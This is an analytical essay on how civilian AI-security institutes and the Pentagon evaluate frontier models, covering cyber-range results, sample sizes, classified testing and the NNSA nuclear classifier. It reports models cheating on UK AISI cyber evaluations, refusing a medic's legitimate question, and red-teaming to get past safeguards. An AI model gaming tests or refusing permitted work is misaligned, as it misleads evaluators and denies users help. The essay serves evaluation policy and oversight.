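Defense analysts start from the needs of the person using the model. Their argument also has to be assembled from several places:

1. A test supports conclusions about the task it sets, and a misuse test sets an attacker's task.
2. A staff officer needs to know how often a model is right when reports conflict, time is short and the enemy is trying to deceive.
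3. The armed forces know their own missions best, and they are adopting models too quickly to wait for a civilian standards body.
4. The Pentagon should therefore build its own tests now.

Khlaaf and Myers West, who fear military use of AI, compare evaluating models to certifying aircraft. Regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its kind, not a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf and Myers West think evaluators should not infer from a model's performance on general puzzles that it can help command troops.

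In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan argue that defense organizations should test models as they would junior staff officers, on whether they can interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. Their search of research preprints found that studies of AI benchmarks grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defense. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity, which the civilian institutes cover. The count leaves out any secret tests, so the Pentagon may have more than it suggests, but contractors and outside scientists cannot use secret tests.

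An experiment at the US Army War College, which trains senior officers, gives some support to this view. In early 2026, three faculty panels gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the college's final oral examination (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton 2026). All four passed without receiving the core course materials. The unscripted questioning revealed differences between them that general tests had missed, and one model did better by a statistically significant margin. An oral examination is very different from a headquarters under attack, so the result is stronger evidence that general tests are weak than that the models are ready for war.

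Older evaluations of Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding targets, are an example of testing closer to military use. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that the software identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. A commander can use that comparison, and a test of whether a model would help a terrorist could not have provided it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that these figures date from 2024 and that the Pentagon has no independent way to tell whether the gap has closed.

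Kane and Chaudhry also come closest to saying that the Pentagon shouldn't wait for Commerce. Since January 2026, Pentagon strategy has called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release, while CAISI, they note, has published only draft guidance on automated benchmarks. They want Congress to pay for testing centers that would repeat accuracy and hacking tests on each new version of a model and measure how carefully people check its advice under time pressure. They would put the centers in universities and federally funded research centers, with part of the work outside the Pentagon, because the department now relies on vendors to assess their own products. They want this testing kept separate from misuse testing, and they are as worried as AI Now about testers who are too close to the seller.

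Pentagon officials have acted on similar reasoning, though none appears to have publicly told the department not to wait for Commerce. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for a system to test any contractor's model against "mission-specific benchmarks". Peck (2026) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence joined the request. The project is called Mystic Depot, according to ExecutiveGov. The system must simulate failing networks, attack the model with hostile prompts, and compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* would go further and have CDAO coordinate a permanent testing program led by the department.

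The Pentagon's leaders favor a shared check on misuse. Military Times' *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, endorsed a 30-day federal examination of models that could be used as weapons. He thought the government could use the time to find vulnerable systems in electricity grids and public hospitals.

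### The cost of doing the work twice

The main objection to separate military testing is that it duplicates work. People who can get the best performance from a frontier model are hard to hire, and every new model needs its own tests. Some Trump administration officials made this complaint about the June order, which they thought gave a new group the job CAISI was doing, according to the Hindustan Times. The overlap was real in that case, since NSA and CAISI both want to know how well a model can hack.

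Mission tests overlap much less, because CAISI does not test whether a model can plan a supply convoy. But both kinds of tester need scaffolding and a way to run and record many attempts, and the Defense Innovation Unit's request for automated attacks resembles what civilian institutes already do when they probe safeguards. UK AISI gives its testing software away, so a military team could start from that and spend its effort on questions that only soldiers can write. Jensen and Atalan would welcome this kind of sharing, since their proposed collection of defense tests would bring in universities, nonprofits and companies.

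Some duplication can be useful. If two teams build their tools separately and get very different scores from the same model, one of them has probably made a mistake, which a single shared system could repeat everywhere. That is a reason to occasionally test the most important models a second time, but it hardly justifies two complete programs with separate engineers. The Pentagon would still have to pay to find out whether its own people make better decisions with the model than without it, because nobody else can do that.

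## Whether one kind of test can serve the other

The more of each other's work civilian institutes and military testers can reuse, the more wasteful it is for both to test the same model. They could exchange methods, such as software and ways of prompting, or results, such as a model's score. Methods are fairly easy to share, but results are much harder to reuse, even when both sides care about the same skill, because each side designs its tests to avoid a different mistake.

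| | National-security evaluation | Operational test |
|---|---|---|
| What testers want to know | Whether a model can give dangerous help at all | Whether a system helps its users do a job |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | In place, as the users will get them |
| User | An attacker, or an AI agent working alone | Ordinary service members with ordinary training |
| Failure that matters most | Testers miss an ability that an attacker later finds | The system breaks down or misleads people in the field |
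| Sample size | Often about ten attempts at a long task, and one success can be enough | Enough attempts to show how often the system works |

Because they treat safeguards differently, civilian and military testers can judge the same result in opposite ways. Suppose an army medic asks a chatbot how a nerve agent affects the body, because she may have to treat people exposed to it, and the chatbot refuses. An operational tester would count that as a failure. A civilian evaluator testing the safeguards might count it as a success, and one measuring dangerous knowledge would probably have used a version that doesn't refuse. The civilian score could be accurate and still mislead the army about how the chatbot will respond to its medics.

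The user can also affect how well a system performs. The Federation of American Scientists memo on military benchmarks describes a Pentagon research program on autonomous air combat in which test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Engineers would have missed this problem if they had tested the software without pilots. Civilian evaluators have less reason to look for it, because criminals who ignore a model's useful advice are less dangerous as a result.

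### A simulated attack on a company network

The best public example for comparing the two kinds of test is a cyber range, a practice network that people or models can attack without harming anyone. UK AISI built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. The attacker starts with a foothold inside and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar programs function. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

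According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, testers gave the models a standard agent design and common hacking tools. They grouped the 32 steps into nine milestones to score partial progress. In each attempt, a model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

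The range was easier to attack than a well-run network. It had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked the defensive software that many companies use, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

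Readers can easily overlook that qualification. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, described the work as the first rigorous test of Mythos against "real-world cyber capabilities", although the range lacked things that make real attacks difficult. Someone relying on the model for defense would see the same ten attempts very differently, since, as the company rightly observed, a 70% failure rate would be catastrophic for them.

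### What ten attempts can establish

A threat evaluator mainly needs to know whether the capability exists, and three complete attacks show that it does. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

A military cyber unit might want to use the model to look for weaknesses in its own network. The unit's testers would see that the model failed seven times in ten, and that ten attempts reveal little about its usual performance. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below about 7%, three or more successes would occur less than 2.5% of the time, and if it were above about 65%, three or fewer would be just as rare.

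The width of the interval matters much less to the threat evaluator, because even at a 7% success rate an attacker with ten attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But a commander would probably reject a tool that worked 7% of the time and might accept one that worked 65% of the time under supervision, so ten test attempts are too few to make that decision.

Showing high reliability takes many attempts. Suppose a commander asks for a success rate of at least 90%, and testers want 90% confidence that the model achieves it. They need a run of successes that a model with a true rate of exactly 90% would achieve less than 10% of the time. Such a model has a 0.9ⁿ chance of succeeding *n* times in a row, which is 10.9% for 21 attempts and 9.8% for 22, so testers need 22 successes in a row. If the model fails once, they need 37 successes in 38 attempts.

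Even 22 straight successes on The Last Ones would show reliability only on that range, because every attempt starts from the same simulated company. Operational testers would need networks of different sizes with different software, and would want some of them to have defenders. UK AISI had only two cyber ranges in May 2026.

Small samples can also mislead threat evaluators when a model fails. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31% by the same method. UK AISI gave several older models only five attempts at the full token budget, and the upper limit for a model that failed all five would be about 52%. An institute therefore needs many more attempts to reassure the public that a model can't do something than to show that it can. It also needs strong elicitation, since repeating a badly designed test only produces more failures.

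The comparison between the two versions of Mythos Preview needs similar care. The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and the earlier one in three, but the interval for the newer version's success rate is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. A real improvement is more likely because the newer version also completed UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

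Success rates also depend on how much computing the testers allow. Performance on the range was still improving at 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to improve further with a larger budget. A threat evaluator should therefore allow a large token budget, because a hostile state might use one. An operational tester should use the budget that a unit will have, which may be far smaller on a ship with a poor connection. A success rate in a UK AISI report applies to a model with a particular budget and set of tools, which may differ from those available to a military buyer's units.

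### Where the two kinds of test come closer

Cyberattack is an unusual subject because military hackers may want a model to do almost exactly what a civilian institute fears criminals will do with it. In that case, a misuse test is a reasonable starting point for a mission test, and the military could add defenders, penalties for easily detected actions and more attempts.

UK AISI is making some of these changes for its own reasons. It wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models, and it planned ranges with active monitoring and staff or software that respond to intrusions. Those ranges would be more useful to a military tester than The Last Ones.

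UK AISI already publishes one measure that accounts for reliability. For a set of smaller hacking tasks, it estimates how long human experts would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above that trend.

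But the measure was already reaching its limits. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the others. It also warned that its results do not show how a model would perform against real, defended systems. An 80% success rate on isolated exercises is closer to what a commander wants to know than 3 in 10 on a range, though it does not account for the unit that would use the model.

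Academic researchers have also started to distinguish capability from reliability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) introduced an open collection of cyber ranges and tested each system in three independent runs. The systems completed a fair number of realistic attack tasks, but the researchers concluded that they were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". Three runs are a small sample for judging reliability, but they are enough to identify a system that succeeds once and then fails twice.

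A capability result doesn't predict harm by itself either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports skeptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. That is a good reason not to read 3 in 10 as a forecast. But the lack of a catastrophe does not show that the test was wrong, because developers' safeguards, ordinary network defenses and the small number of capable criminals also affect what happens after a release.

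UK AISI has also tested whether a model can help defenders. Its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers asked frontier models to look for insecure settings in the working cloud system they ran for the institute. This is close to an operational test, and a civilian threat evaluator carried it out.

### Software and methods that both sides can use

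The software that runs a test is the easiest thing to share. UK AISI released its testing platform, Inspect, for anyone to download in spring 2024. A tester supplies the tasks, decides which tools the model may use, and chooses whether to score its answers with a fixed key or another model. Inspect then runs and records the attempts.

A military team could run Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software, on an isolated network without telling anyone outside, and defense bodies may already be doing so. Hogarth, then chair of the institute, argued in the UK AISI progress report that open software could help governments, companies and universities coordinate their testing. Organizations that don't trust each other can use the same software because none of them has to reveal its questions or scores.

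UK AISI has since released many related tools, which it lists on its website. Inspect Evals, released in November 2024, is a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. In August 2025 the institute published a toolkit for keeping agents in a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment meant to stop them from affecting anything outside. In June 2026 it released an engineering playbook that includes parts of the system it uses for its own evaluations.

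A newer tool, optstop, adjusts the sample size during testing by running more attempts where the results are still uncertain and stopping where the estimates are precise or stable enough. A military tester could save a lot of computing this way, but an estimate that is precise enough to rank two models can be too imprecise to show 90% reliability. The tester would therefore have to set the stopping rule to match the reliability that the mission requires.

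Task sets are only partly reusable. A unit could use the institute's hacking tasks to narrow ten models to three, but it would then need its own tasks to choose among them. Sharing a task is also useful only if the scoring suits the new purpose. In The Last Ones, for example, a military tester might subtract points for each action that would alert a defender, which could change the ranking of the models.

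Elicitation methods are useful to both sides in somewhat different ways. UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025 so that evaluators could judge more consistently whether they had brought out a model's full ability. A threat evaluator uses the most effective prompt to find the worst case. A military trainer could teach the same prompt to staff, and testers would measure how many of them remember it when they are tired. If testers used the prompt themselves and reported the result as typical, they would overstate the system's performance.

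Both sides also have to check how a model reached its answer. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing it in the intended way. Cheating could lead a threat evaluator to overestimate a model's skill, and it may matter more to a commander, whose staff may act on the answer. The institute has released tools, including Inspect Scout and Transect, that help people examine long records of an agent's work.

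Human uplift studies are probably the most useful design to share. A study designed to measure how much a model would help a criminal can, with few changes, measure how much it helps staff officers. NIST's November 2026 draft guidance on uplift could help the Pentagon, though NIST did not write it for commanders.

Civilian testers have shown that sharing works when they want to know the same thing. The British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which they found was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. The assessment appeared on the British institute's website about a month after the White House reportedly stopped the American institute, CAISI, from publishing its own assessments. No comparable joint test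 by a civilian institute and a military test organization appears to be public.

### Standards for measurement

Two organizations can exchange results more easily if they report the same details, such as the number of attempts, the token budget, the version of the model and the state of its safeguards. Without these, a defense official who reads "60% success" can't tell whether the figure applies to the product under review.

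NIST is well placed to write such rules. Its AI consortium has one task group on evaluation and measurement methods and another preparing an early draft of a standard for testing and validation, according to MeriTalk (2026). Organizations can join the consortium if they contribute expertise, data, products or models. A common standard would let a military tester see quickly what The Last Ones was missing, though The Last Ones would still not be a military test.

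NIST also started a project that is closer to a buyer's concerns. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported on July 27 that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation would supply exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. Because these grades measure how well models perform, and not only how dangerous they are, some could help a military office narrow its choices. If NIST chose to cover document summarization, for example, a poor grade would be a good reason to skip a field trial, while a good grade would only justify holding one.

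### DualChem and the company that made it

DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI built with CAISI, shows how far a written test can serve both civilian institutes and defense testers. It has 600 questions, a much larger sample than ten attempts at a network attack. If a model answered each question once and got half right, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. The gap between the typical accuracy of about 50% and the best models' 67% is therefore too large to be luck, at least for questions like these.

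The 67% score still means different things to different users. CAISI can treat it as a warning about how much chemistry a model could teach a novice. An army unit that cleans up chemical weapons might want the same knowledge, but a model that gets one question in three wrong would be dangerous to rely on unless an expert checked its answers. The unit would also need to know which questions the model gets wrong and whether its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones.

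Another of Scale's findings applies to both civilian and defense testing. Its researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and little benefit, and less often when the reverse was true. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that they found no such relationship. A civilian evaluator would see this as a weakness in the safeguards, and a military buyer would learn that the model cannot be trusted to judge which questions to answer. It may refuse a unit with a legitimate reason to ask and help someone with a bad one.

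Scale has also worked on tests for the defense side. In February 2024 it began a pilot project with the Pentagon on a framework for testing models intended for defense use, as part of a wider effort for the CDAO. Its research agreement with CAISI was announced a year later. Experienced staff may be the most important thing that passed between the projects. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon uses DualChem or that DualChem includes questions from the earlier work.

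Max Fenkell, who leads Scale's government relations, said the company could repeat the DualChem process in any subject the government cares about and create testing capacity for the whole government. He has a commercial interest in that idea, but the process could plausibly transfer to military subjects if the Pentagon supplied its own experts and decided what counts as a good answer.

### The Pentagon's own assessment team

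Congress has required the Pentagon to build a common system for assessing the models it uses. The requirement is in section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*), which took effect in December 2025. The section requires the Secretary of Defense to form a cross-functional team under the head of the CDAO (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025).

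The team must write a standard framework for assessing models now in use and department-wide guidelines for judging future ones. The framework must cover performance standards, test procedures, documentation, security and ethical principles. The team must also match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the intended use. For example, a model that drafts routine letters would need less testing than one that helps choose targets.

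The schedule is slow compared with the pace of new models:

- June 1, 2026: the Secretary forms the team.
- January 1, 2027: the Secretary names organizations to lead on particular uses of AI.
- June 1, 2027: the team finishes the framework.
- January 1, 2028: the Secretary finishes assessing all major AI systems with it.
- December 31, 2030: the team ends, and another part of the department takes over its duties.

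A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other department work, and either is part of a high-impact information system or could cause serious harm if compromised. GenAI.mil has 1.7 million users and probably meets the other two conditions. But the Pentagon wants to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, so commanders could use several generations of models before the first full round of assessments ends.

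Section 1533 does not require the team to consult NIST and gives no civilian agency a seat. The listed members come from the Pentagon's technology, research and purchasing offices, the military services and the combatant commands, which run operations in a region or field. The list leaves out the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic testing of weapons. The section therefore guarantees a place to the officials who buy systems but not to the independent testers, though the Secretary can add other parts of the department.

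Paragraph (a)(5)(G) of the law requires the framework to include procedures for the Pentagon to use other executive agencies' model assessments to meet its own requirements. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its assessments would qualify for consideration. For the security review, the team could accept a CAISI test of whether outsiders can trick a model into ignoring its instructions. It could then spend its own time testing whether the model helps a logistics officer.

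Accepting civilian assessments would be especially valuable because CAISI often sees a model before its public release, so its findings could be ready on the first of the Pentagon's 30 days. But the law lets the team decide which assessments count, and it does not require CAISI to supply them. The team could write a procedure so demanding that no civilian test would meet it. Congress asked for briefings to its defense committees, not public reports, so outsiders may not find out how often the Pentagon uses the procedure.

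Civilian test results are easier to reuse for foreign models. Section 1532 of the same act bars the Pentagon from using or acquiring systems from DeepSeek and certain other foreign developers, though the Secretary can waive the ban for research and evaluation. CAISI has already tested DeepSeek's models. Pentagon officials who need to know what an adversary could do with those models can begin with CAISI's work, because they too are evaluating a threat.

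The legal publication Lawfare notes that section 6603 of the act separately directs the intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. These standards, the Pentagon's framework and NIST's guidance could easily describe the same test in three ways. A developer that follows all three would then have to repeat work that a common reporting format could prevent.

Buyers can also get test results from the companies themselves. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that the Pentagon issued contract guidance in October 2026 that lets purchasing officials ask vendors how they evaluated a model and what safeguards it has. The guidance mainly enforces the administration's rules on political neutrality, but a developer that had received findings from CAISI could include them in its reply. This would be an awkward way for two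 parts of the government to communicate, since the company would choose what to pass on.

### The 2027 defense bill and continuous testing

Congress has not settled what comes after section 1533. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October 2026 the House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 defense act, while the Senate's was still at the committee stage. Defense Daily reported in November that negotiators were still working on a final text (*HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*).

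The May 2026 subcommittee draft that began the House's work on AI in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* is mainly meant to speed up deployment. Section 1512 of the draft would have the CDAO create a rapid deployment framework so that the Pentagon's shared AI platforms could offer a new system within 30 days of its public release. The framework would include adversarial security testing, a register of each model's versions and performance, and the reuse of documents from earlier security approvals.

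The draft would complement section 1533 more than replace it, but it does little to connect the two. Section 1533 is not among the several earlier laws that the draft says the new framework must fit with, although a general clause requires compliance with all applicable testing rules. The draft's section on the framework does not mention NIST or CAISI either. If Congress adopts this text unchanged, one Pentagon framework will govern how models get onto the platforms quickly and another will govern how officials assess them, and the CDAO will have to reconcile the two.

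A model can change substantially without getting a new name, as the two versions of Mythos Preview illustrate, and an old test result may then no longer apply. Section 1513 of the draft addresses this problem. It would require the Pentagon to set procedures for fielding systems quickly after a material change to their software, models or data, and testing requirements that increase with the risk of the mission. The section covers autonomous weapons and AI that influences decisions to use force, but not office chatbots.

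The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that military benchmarks measure how accurately a model performs specific tasks, such as identifying objects in satellite images, and whether its advice follows the rules on when troops may use force. It also calls for measuring delays, performance under stress and resistance to manipulated data. Testing would continue after purchase, because a model's performance can decline as conditions change. The memo acknowledges that there is no agreement on how often to repeat the tests and asks the department to study the question.

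The memo proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. That seems modest for an organization that plans to use every leading model, particularly if each new version must be tested dozens of times on each important task. The memo's best idea for cooperation is a shared collection of military benchmarks, which the CDAO would maintain with the Defense Innovation Unit and the government's council of chief AI officers. Civilian agencies on that council, including NIST, would contribute their methods so that the Pentagon does not develop its tests alone.

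Some members of Congress want the Pentagon to study effects that neither kind of test usually covers. The *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026* (Kelly and Cotton, 2026), a bill from a Democratic and a Republican senator, would require the Secretary to assess how AI affects troops' effectiveness, readiness and ability to keep their skills. For example, a navigator who uses a model every day may work faster for a year and then be unable to plot a course when the network fails. Testers could find this only by following the same people over time and sometimes taking the model away, which takes far longer than testing an attack on a simulated network.

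Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed that the Pentagon review catastrophic risks from its own purchase and use of advanced AI, including risks from greater autonomy. For that review, defense officials would need the methods of the civilian institutes, which have spent years testing whether agents exceed their instructions. They would have to apply those methods to the version of a model that the Pentagon runs, with its own data and connections, because the institutes' published results describe a different system.

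## What classification adds to a test and what it costs

Civilian and military testers can reuse each other's work only if they are allowed to see it. A government can keep a test's tasks, pass mark or result secret without hiding all three. Each kind of secrecy protects something different and has its own drawbacks.

Classification is stricter than the confidentiality a company uses for a private test such as DualChem. When the US government classifies a question, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read it, and they can go to prison for disclosing it. The question must also stay on approved computers, so testers must run the model there.

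### Secret tasks

Classified tasks let testers use what they know about an adversary. An NSA analyst could base a hacking task on a technique that a foreign intelligence service used last month. If the task had to be public, the analyst would have to use a textbook example instead, and the score would mostly measure how well the model knows published techniques.

Secrecy also keeps tasks out of training data. Testers can keep tasks secret without classifying them, as Scale did with DualChem. But a private question can leak during use, because a developer can record whatever people send to a model on its servers. One set of reasoning puzzles that CAISI (2026) used to test a Chinese model is only "semi-private", since a few outside parties may have seen it. A classified test prevents such leaks if the model runs on the government's own computers.

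Classifying a test prevents outsiders from checking it. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI thinks its instructions, scaffolding and token budget probably explain the difference, which it could notice only because others had run the same tasks. If a weak setup lowered scores on NSA's classified cyber benchmark, nobody could catch the mistake by comparing them with outside results.

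### Secret pass marks

A pass mark is the score above which officials treat a model as dangerous. Hiding it keeps developers from aiming just below it and conceals what officials think their defenses can withstand. If a government announced that a model becomes dangerous once it can take over a certain power-station controller within a day, hostile readers would learn that officials worry about that controller.

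Classifying the threshold mainly burdens developers. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't predict whether its next model will exceed it or plan for the extra testing that would follow. The public also wouldn't know if officials raised the threshold shortly before a favored company's launch.

Officials could reduce these drawbacks by describing the mark in words and keeping the number secret. A developer who read "able to attack a defended company network from start to finish without human help" would know roughly what to look for, but not what score to aim below.

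### Secret results

A test result can be dangerous even if the questions are harmless. A ranking of ten models by how well they answer questions about nerve agents would show a poisoner which one to use. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data. The comparison is a fair criticism of how little the public learns about AI, but crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash, whereas the ranking could help someone choose a model to misuse.

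A developer needs the details of a classified test result to fix its model, but without cleared staff it may learn only that the model failed. It could then make the model refuse every question on the subject, which would shut out students and doctors, or make a narrower change and miss the real problem. One cleared employee helps only a little, because that person is not allowed to share the details with the uncleared engineers who would make the change.

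According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. CEPA writes that they would have let users develop biological weapons and that all of them were fixed by the release. The claim about weapons is stronger than the finding supports, since getting past a model's safeguards is only one step toward making a weapon. OpenAI could hardly have fixed the flaws without learning what they were. The public learned only their number and subject, which were of little use to an attacker.

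Classification may also keep findings from allies. If American officials discovered that a widely sold model could defeat common hospital software, and marked the finding for Americans only, British hospitals would stay exposed to the attack.

### The nuclear tests of Claude

The best-documented case of classified testing began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started to examine Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

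The NNSA specialists' knowledge of weapons design is secret, so they had to test the model in a classified setting. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, to prepare Claude for government use. The specialists then red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, looking for ways people could misuse it to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot ran through February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

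Anthropic did not disclose what the specialists found. It told Axios it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so they could run their own tests, but no public account describes what it shared.

After a year of this work, NNSA gave Anthropic what the company describes as a list of risk indicators, meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's team read it. The company could therefore build a defense that recognized the kind of conversation in which someone might ask secret questions, without learning which ones Claude had answered correctly.

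Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Testing it was difficult because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of invented conversations, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the program and repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts.

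In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed were therefore 3.8% of the whole set, which implies that about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2). With about 300 prompts, roughly 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a long-run false-alarm rate as high as about 4.5%, by the method used earlier for the cyber range.

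Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter, because very few people who mention nuclear weapons want to build one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 conversations a month touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them come from would-be bomb makers. The classifier would probably catch at least nine of the ten. If it also flagged 1% of the others, staff would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms.

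Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude's real traffic and got some false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic has not published a detection rate for real traffic and can't easily calculate one, because it doesn't know how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

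Most of what NNSA learned about the models is still secret. The public doesn't know whether either version of Claude gave a correct and useful answer about weapons design, or whether later versions do better. The 96% figure describes the filter, though readers could easily mistake it for a finding about the model. Anthropic's announcement leaves out the indicators, although the company promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters. Such a filter works only while the developer runs the model, so it can't protect against an open model that someone has downloaded.

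NNSA and Anthropic began working together directly four months before the US institute signed its first agreement with the company, and Anthropic's account mentions no role for the institute. One agency and one willing developer evidently didn't need a civilian body to bring them together. The institute could be more useful if five developers each needed such a list and several agencies each had secrets to contribute.

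### What CAISI publishes about Chinese models

CAISI's most detailed public reports are about Chinese models, which it can test without the developers' help. American officials also have a political interest in the comparison. When NIST released the first report on DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates".

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before it had any results and ran the model on cloud computers. To check its setup, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

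CAISI combined the results with a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students taking exams. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when the ability equals the difficulty. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the record of which models solved which tasks, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success.

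DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points, give or take 28, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about three times in four and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the leading American models. Going by DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months.

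The difference between the two estimates is some evidence for keeping tasks private. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not released, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. But DeepSeek's model also did worse on a hacking test that CAISI assembled from a university's training challenges, by an estimated 32% to 46%. The private test may have been harder or required more multi-step work, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from questions the model had already seen.

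Because CAISI published its numbers, other people could dispute them. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's data showed a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index showed a fairly steady one. It also raised the suspicion that the center had a political agenda. The AI Security Institute reported a narrowing gap in hacking ability, with two open Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, matching closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. All three findings can be right because they cover different skills, but a reader with only CAISI's figure would get a more reassuring picture.

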